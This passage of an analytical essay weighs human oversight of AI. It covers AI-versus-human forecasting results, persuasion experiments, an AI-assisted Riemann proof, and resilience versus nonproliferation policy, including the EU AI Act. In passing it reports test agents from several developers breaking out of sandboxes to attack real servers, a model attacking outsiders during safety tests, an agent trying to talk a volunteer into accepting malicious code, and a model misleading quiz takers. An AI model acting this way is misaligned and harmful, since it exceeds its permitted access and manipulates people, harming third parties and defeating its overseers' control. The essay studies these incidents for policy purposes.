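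An AI company that uses a model for its own research is deploying it, even if no customer ever sees it. Stix and colleagues count this among the high-stakes settings. The agents may write training code, run experiments on large computing clusters and help test other models. A mistake by an acne app harms a patient, whereas a mistake in training code could end up in every copy of the next model.

AI companies that use their own models for research lack most of the checks that slow hospitals down. In Utah, the company proposes what its AI may do, outside clinicians review the proposal, and the state must approve it. An AI company doing its own research trains the model, decides what it can access and judges whether the supervision is good enough, within whatever limits the law sets. It has no patients who might sue and no licensing board to object. The commercial reward is also unusually direct,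 because faster research helps the company build its next product before its rivals do.

The company has some reason to be careful, since its own code and computers are at risk. But OpenAI severely restricted its test environments only after the July attacks, and Hugging Face suffered some of the damage. So I expect less restraint in AI research than in medicine.

A company could still copy Utah's approach by having staff approve everything an agent does at first and relaxing the rule as the agent earns trust, but it would be hard to decide when the agent has earned it. Two physicians can read 100 acne prescriptions in a few hours and say whether they agree with them, but researchers can't read everything that hundreds of agents write. As the work gets harder, they may also no longer be able to tell whether it is right. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that full autonomy can make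 sense when a task is so complicated that people would only introduce errors. In AI research, such tasks are also the ones where a company would gain the most from removing its staff from the process, and where agreement between the staff and the AI would be least useful as a test of safety.

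## Whether AI outperforms people who use AI

A company has a practical reason to keep its staff involved as long as people working with AI outperform AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think people with AI usually will. They believe people became powerful by adopting tools, so they compare AI with people who use AI, not with people who work without it.

Suppose a forecaster scores 63 out of 100 alone, an AI system scores 69, and the two together score 71. The AI adds 8 points to the forecaster's score, and the forecaster adds 2 to the AI's. If a better model scores 75 alone and 77 with the forecaster, the improvement has made people more capable too. But if the pair scores only 75, the forecaster adds nothing. The employer could save money by removing the forecaster, and might have to if a competitor did so first. Control over the work would then tend to pass to the AI system or to whoever runs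 it.

A person who has the AI's answer can always submit it unchanged, so a person using AI does worse than the AI alone only by being slower or more expensive, or by overruling it when it was right. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison easier for people to pass than it looks, since a person can tie with the AI without doing anything useful. What the person adds is better evidence about power than whether the person and the AI together match the AI alone.

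### The two predictions

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applied particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is that forecasting and persuasion have a high "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly random. For example, nobody can beat 50% at calling a fair coin. The two think people are already close to the limit in both tasks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the limit can move. Better polling makes better forecasts possible, and research done with AI might improve how people train. But they don't think forecasting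 benefits from enormous amounts of computation the way chess does, so a trained team with simple tools should get close to the best possible accuracy.

The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit, and that forecasting may even be fairly close to it, but sees no reason to place it at the human level. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor would have set the limit too low in the past. They would have set it at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without tools in 2020.

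Scott Alexander returned to the forecasting prediction in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and admitted he had found no decisive refutation. He proposed testing it by watching whether AI keeps improving after it matches the best people. If it stops there, that level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion too. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He thought the answer would be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

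### The forecasting results

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a series of tournaments that compare ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions in spring 2026, and the professionals forecast 99 of them. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, for example by taking the median probability on yes-or-no questions, and scored the two teams against each other. A lead of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

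| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The choice of bots mattered much more, as a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

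AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first win by an AI that September, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. In the summer tournament that Wilson analysed, four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot.

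Results from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, are similar. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for an ordinary person. Answering 50-50 to every question would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100. Nobody knows how much of the gap between the top scores and 100 can be closed.

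### Whether the tournaments test the prediction

The first prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but hasn't meaningfully outperformed them. This supports the prediction less than it seems to, because we would expect a tie both if people and AI were near the limit of forecasting accuracy and if AI were passing people as it improved. The bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year.

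Metaculus's questions also match the prediction only partly, because they cover business, sport, space and cryptocurrencies as well as elections and geopolitics. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In spring the bots led by about 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, a more natural form for asking whether a war will start. These samples are small, but an overall tie could hide a human lead on geopolitics. The overall spring result had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. If a third of the questions had been about geopolitics, the margin for those alone would have been roughly 6 points, too wide to detect a modest lead by either side.

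Metaculus created the human "team" afterwards by combining individual forecasts, so it also wasn't quite what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Combining forecasts improves accuracy by cancelling out errors, but it doesn't require anyone to discuss the question.

It is also unclear how much AI the professionals used. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the question now is how much human supervision the AI still needs. The summer tie suggests that the professionals added little to AI if they used it heavily, but they might have won with its help if they used none.

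ForecastBench is a worse test of people who use AI. Its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, before the current models existed, and they answered different questions from the ones AI systems answer now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the benchmark's adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

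Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price. The best AI system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between them on these questions may therefore mainly show that both know when to trust the market price, which already combines the judgement of many people and, increasingly, of their bots.

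A proper test would have three groups answer the same geopolitical questions at the same time: AI alone, trained teams without AI, and trained teams with the same AI. The gap between the first and third groups would show how much people still add.

There are some signs that people add something to AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them, and the firm's *Not So Fast* reports that language models had not matched superforecasters in its work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and admits that its sample is small. It plausibly attributes the gap to AIs tied to market prices, which move whenever the market overreacts, while a disciplined person can leave a forecast unchanged.

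People may also keep an advantage on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. An advantage on conditional questions would matter more for power than one on ordinary questions, because people making decisions need to know what each choice would cause.

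### Equal accuracy at a much lower price

An AI forecaster can change who has power without being more accurate than people. When Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, it answered 7% in five minutes, for $8, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Commissioning a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so many people who could never have afforded good forecasts can now get them. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will add to human abilities.

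But the low cost of AI forecasts also makes human review look expensive. If checking an $8 forecast takes an expert a day, most users will skip the check unless the expert greatly improves the answer. Harford also points out that planning exercises are valuable partly because they make decision-makers think through what might happen, and a manager who buys a forecast misses that benefit.

Preseen shows how forecasting skill becomes power and what limits that power. Its founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. The AI needed an account to do this, and the company keeps the money. The founder didn't expect to repeat the feat, because Kalshi has only so much easy money and the AI had already taken it. A better forecaster would also be limited by how much money there is to win on Kalshi.

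### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion fits the prediction less well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments, which tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people across 707 political issues. Training and prompting models to persuade made more difference than using larger models, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But the researchers measured changes in political opinions, and someone who comes to favour a different tax policy hasn't necessarily acted on that opinion, let alone acted against their own interest.

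*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), comes closer. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders, who also had a financial incentive. It did so even when it argued for wrong answers, and the quiz takers it misled earned less money.

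This counts somewhat against the second prediction, since people did act against their financial interest. But they thought they were choosing the right answer, and they lost only a small payment. Talking someone out of their savings may be much harder. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, while the prediction is about trained people, and the experiment did not compare Claude with people working with Claude.

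Outside the laboratory, the agent in AISI's July tests failed to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but one refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed.

For persuasion, comparing AI with people who use AI also leaves out the person being persuaded. A fraudster who uses AI may well be as persuasive as AI acting alone, but that doesn't protect the victim. The victim's safety depends on whether people who use AI to check messages can resist people or systems that use AI to write them, which neither experiment tested.

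### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. The conjecture was one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions with a million-dollar prize for each. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had that summer given AI a 5% chance of solving any of them during the year.

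Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The human share of the work therefore shrank as it went on. This is much better evidence than a tied tournament that an expert's contribution can become small even on a very hard intellectual task, but it doesn't show that the contribution was zero. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge's early guidance, or whether Alpöge could have found it with a weaker model.

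The proof also gave Claude no new access. Claude has now met the part of Amodei's definition about proving unsolved theorems, but it still can't order materials without a supplier account. Any resulting power is more likely to go to Anthropic, which decides who can use its models and at what price. If mathematicians come to need such models for their best work, the company will have some influence over which problems get solved.

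People still decided whether to accept the result, but they relied on checks rather than on reading the proof. The first version had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months, but Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Mathematicians can therefore still reject an AI's mistakes when they can't keep up with it.

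Few other tasks have such a check. Nobody can score the forecast about colds until 2040. A finance director who follows an AI's advice on a ten-year investment has nothing like Lean to test it with, and the company will have spent the money before anyone can tell whether the advice was good.

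## Where to put protection: on the model or on its surroundings

Hospitals can limit what their AI may prescribe, shops can limit what their agents may buy, and Utah can put an acne app back under full physician review, but these controls don't restrict a criminal who runs the same model somewhere else. Attackers can connect a model to any tool they have, give it every permission they hold, and switch to another model if the first one refuses.

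Misuse is a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor, who favor managing AI mainly through its surroundings. They accept that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they rely instead on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by limiting who can obtain or release capable models.

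### The case against relying on nonproliferation

Keeping nuclear weapons scarce has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and they estimate that the models available to everyone trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce for longer would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and probably license new releases.

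Computer chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recommends using them as a chokepoint because only a handful of firms produce the specialised chips that leading models need. Governments could then license the largest training runs. But chip controls affect who can train a model and do little about models that developers have already published. Just Security expects the controls only to buy time.

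The cost of matching an old model also falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. A rule for the few most capable models can still work as costs fall, because it always applies to only a few developers. But a rule meant to keep one ability scarce would have to cover more people every year, eventually perhaps including private individuals.

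Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle. If a society's main defence is that few people can build a dangerous model, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could remove that defence everywhere at once. The damage would be worse if the society had neglected its other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers can use them, but defenders have gained more, partly because they have better access to the systems they test. The internet's early years went less smoothly, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites.

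The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a fuzzer only finds flaws, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face also used flaws to get into dozens of servers. Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they install the fix in time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended and will be at real risk.

### The steps between a model and its harm

Bernardi and colleagues made the argument for resilience more systematic. They use "societal adaptation" to mean reducing the expected harm from a given set of AI capabilities that have spread to a given extent. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

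They divide the path to harm into five steps. Protection at the first two steps changes the model or who can get it, and protection at the last three is adaptation. The table applies their scheme to phishing, their own example, and to an engineered pathogen.

| Step | Kind of protection | Phishing | An engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer creates the capability | On the model | Train it to refuse harmful requests | Remove dangerous knowledge of virology |
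| Users get access to it | On the model | Close the accounts of users who break the rules | Offer the full model only to vetted users |
| Someone tries to use it for harm | Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| The attempt succeeds | Defence | Train staff and flag suspicious messages | Stockpile protective equipment |
| The damage spreads | Remedy | Plant misleading documents among the real ones | Detect outbreaks early and develop vaccines |

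The effects of adaptation at several steps multiply. Suppose criminals send 10,000 phishing emails, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for a total of $5 million. If AI lets the criminals send three times as many, the loss rises to $15 million. If better protection then halves the number of emails, the success rate and the cost of each success, the loss falls to about $1.9 million, which is less than before AI. None of the three measures has to work very well, and a new model that weakened one of them would leave the other two in place.

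These measures also avoid a problem with model refusals that Narayanan and Kapoor identified. A marketing department may ask a model for the same friendly email as a fraudster. A company that requires a second employee to approve access to sensitive files doesn't have to work out who wrote the email or why.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that information is only one of the things a biological attacker needs. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones. This works whether the customer got help from an AI system, a textbook or a colleague. It would also work against an AI system acting for itself, since Yudkowsky's scenario depends on laboratories filling such an order without questioning it.

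However, DNA screening is a chokepoint too, and an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't screen. Screening should still be easier to enforce than restrictions on models, because it controls a physical product, which is harder to copy than a file. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to uranium. Their approach therefore still relies on chokepoints, but on more of them and in better places.

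### The case for restricting models

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who finds their account of AI's economic effects persuasive but worries much more about AI's dangers. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) describes the fear that recursive self-improvement will quickly give AI terrifying abilities. He notes that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he also argues that AI's risks are emergent, so even developers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do.

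Unforeseen dangers are a serious problem for resilience, because people have to know roughly what to defend. Governments can ask for DNA screening because biologists know that many attacks would need made-to-order DNA. When nobody has foreseen a danger, nobody knows which step to protect. Holding back a model reduces all the dangers of releasing it, including the unforeseen ones.

Training a model for useful work can also give it dangerous abilities. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) observe that advanced hacking skills emerged when developers trained models to do software engineering. They expect training for biological research to produce models that could help people design weapons. But a regulator who restricts only models known to be dangerous has to discover the danger first. To guard against undiscovered dangers, the regulator would have to hold back models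 that look harmless, which would also deprive students and scientists of useful tools.

Restricting access to a model also gives defenders time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that early access for defenders can help, but they think a few months is the most anyone can gain. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose open models will match a new hacking ability in four months. A browser company that can repair its software in six weeks will finish well before then, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment will be exposed for the last 20 months.

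Leicht and Phillips-Robins find the same difference between software and biology. A delay of a few weeks may have been enough for some software companies, but vaccines, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take far longer. A delay therefore helps least against biological attacks, where people may need it most, unless governments have already started preparing these defences.

Another argument for delay is that a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and users can strip out the model's safeguards. If the developer waits too long, it loses some months of benefit but can still release the model. So when a danger is uncertain but potentially very large, even someone who expects resilience to provide most of the protection has a reason to delay publishing the weights.

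### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic chose such a delay. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reportedly find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including flaws their makers didn't know about. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to helping them strengthen their systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins name the browser developer Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks among those that used the model to repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

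Anthropic left Mythos's abilities as they were and limited its power by choosing who could use it. A browser company can repair a flaw that Mythos finds, but a criminal who found it first could use it for thousands of break-ins. Project Glasswing therefore combined the two policies by restricting access to the model in order to make society more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such projects important but insufficient, because most schools and hospitals have nobody who could use a model like this to defend them.

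The restriction was breached almost immediately. Before the end of April, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. The restriction also depended on one company's judgement. Just Security wrote at the time that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

The US government soon intervened, but in a disorderly way. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that such sudden bans will make developers less willing to report a danger. An executive who discovers that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon might hesitate to tell officials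 who may shut the product down, leaving the government less time to prepare.

Restricting who can use a model also doesn't stop it from misbehaving for a user its developer trusts. The UK's AI Security Institute is the kind of organisation a careful developer would approve, yet a later model, Mythos 5, attacked outsiders during the institute's tests.

### Who will build the defences

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience has one large political disadvantage. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, companies and local bodies. A restriction on AI companies may need only a presidential order, and it places the cost on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's work on resilience so far as underwhelming.

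A well-defended society could probably tolerate capable models in many people's hands, but the models may spread before anyone has built the defences. This may be the best objection to relying on society's defences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), by three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. Power grids and water systems may therefore be developing new weaknesses while attackers get better tools.

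Slow government alone is a poor argument for restriction, though, because restriction also requires government competence. A government needs experts who can test a model, a standard for deciding what is too dangerous, and clear legal authority. The reversals of June 2026 suggest that the US had too little of all three.

Countries may have a selfish reason to improve their protection. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a country's success with AI depends on what remains after subtracting its losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to such incidents. Another starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 20. Eight years after the first country started, both have a net total of 480 units, and the second then moves ahead.

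Jackson expects accidents to continue however hard developers try to prevent them, because AI is entering systems too complex for anyone to foresee how failures will interact. He therefore puts more weight on how people deploy AI, and on the society around it, than on how developers build it. He cites a survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had mature rules for governing autonomous agents. His economic argument works best for damage that stays where it happens. A country gains much less from screening DNA carefully if its neighbours do no screening, since a pathogen can cross the border.

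The idea of adaptation has spread since Bernardi and colleagues wrote about it in 2024. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also treats resilience as necessary because other safeguards will sometimes fail. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They still expect organisations to change slowly, but they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, attackers will get new tools faster than most institutions can change, which makes resilience more urgent but also harder to achieve in time.

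### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and their uses. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks their models pose, regardless of what customers later do with them. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Other duties depend on what a system is for. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, assessing loan applicants, or running critical infrastructure, carry duties such as keeping records and having people oversee the system. A firm would have these duties if it used a model to rank job applicants, but not if it used the same model to write birthday messages. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations begin with the deployment context.

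The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, the Act relies much more heavily on its duties for models, although firms still have to obey other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

The duties on models also have a weakness. Just Security points out that the Act requires developers to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much or how to measure the reduction. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU insists that its law is strong enough because it can impose huge fines or even bans. Those penalties give developers a strong reason to comply, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk.

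### Whether the Act covers testing

The attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out in the summer's tests are the first serious trial of these powers. In August the Commission asked leading developers about their security and safety practices, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission's first requests to leading developers included whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

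Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission also wants to know whether the attacks hit any EU-based organisations. Publicly, it has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. This matters for OpenAI because an internal research model did most of the hacking.

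The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to test their agents in sealed environments, which favours the companies, but the agents attacked real servers, which favours the Commission.

If the exemption does cover these tests, the Act will have a large gap, because a model tested with its filters switched off may be more dangerous than it is after release. Just Security's proposed power to pause releases would leave the same gap, since regulators could step in only when a developer wanted to make the model widely available. The problem also extends beyond two companies. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing login details.

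### Threats that each kind of protection handles badly

Slowing development would reduce the danger from internal models too, which a rule about releases would not. Soares reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A pause would work only while every leading developer kept to it, so it is brittle in the way Kapoor and Narayanan dislike. It also wouldn't affect models people can already download.

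Protection on the model does little to prevent harm from weak programs with too much access, such as Knight Capital's trading software. Limits on that software's access would have helped far more than any rule about how developers train models.

Limits set by deployers protect against mistakes and misbehaviour in their own systems, but attackers don't have to accept them. Both these limits and a filter that checks one message at a time would also miss harm spread thinly over many users, such as the slight anxiety caused by the email assistant.

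Resilience is least adequate when a single successful attack can cause a catastrophe. Cutting losses by seven-eighths would be a great achievement against phishing, but the same cut in the chance of an engineered pandemic could still leave an unacceptable risk, because one pandemic might kill millions. For that threat, DNA screening and restrictions on models both seem worthwhile, and governments would have to start building stockpiles and monitoring for outbreaks long before a developer announced a model that could help design a pathogen.
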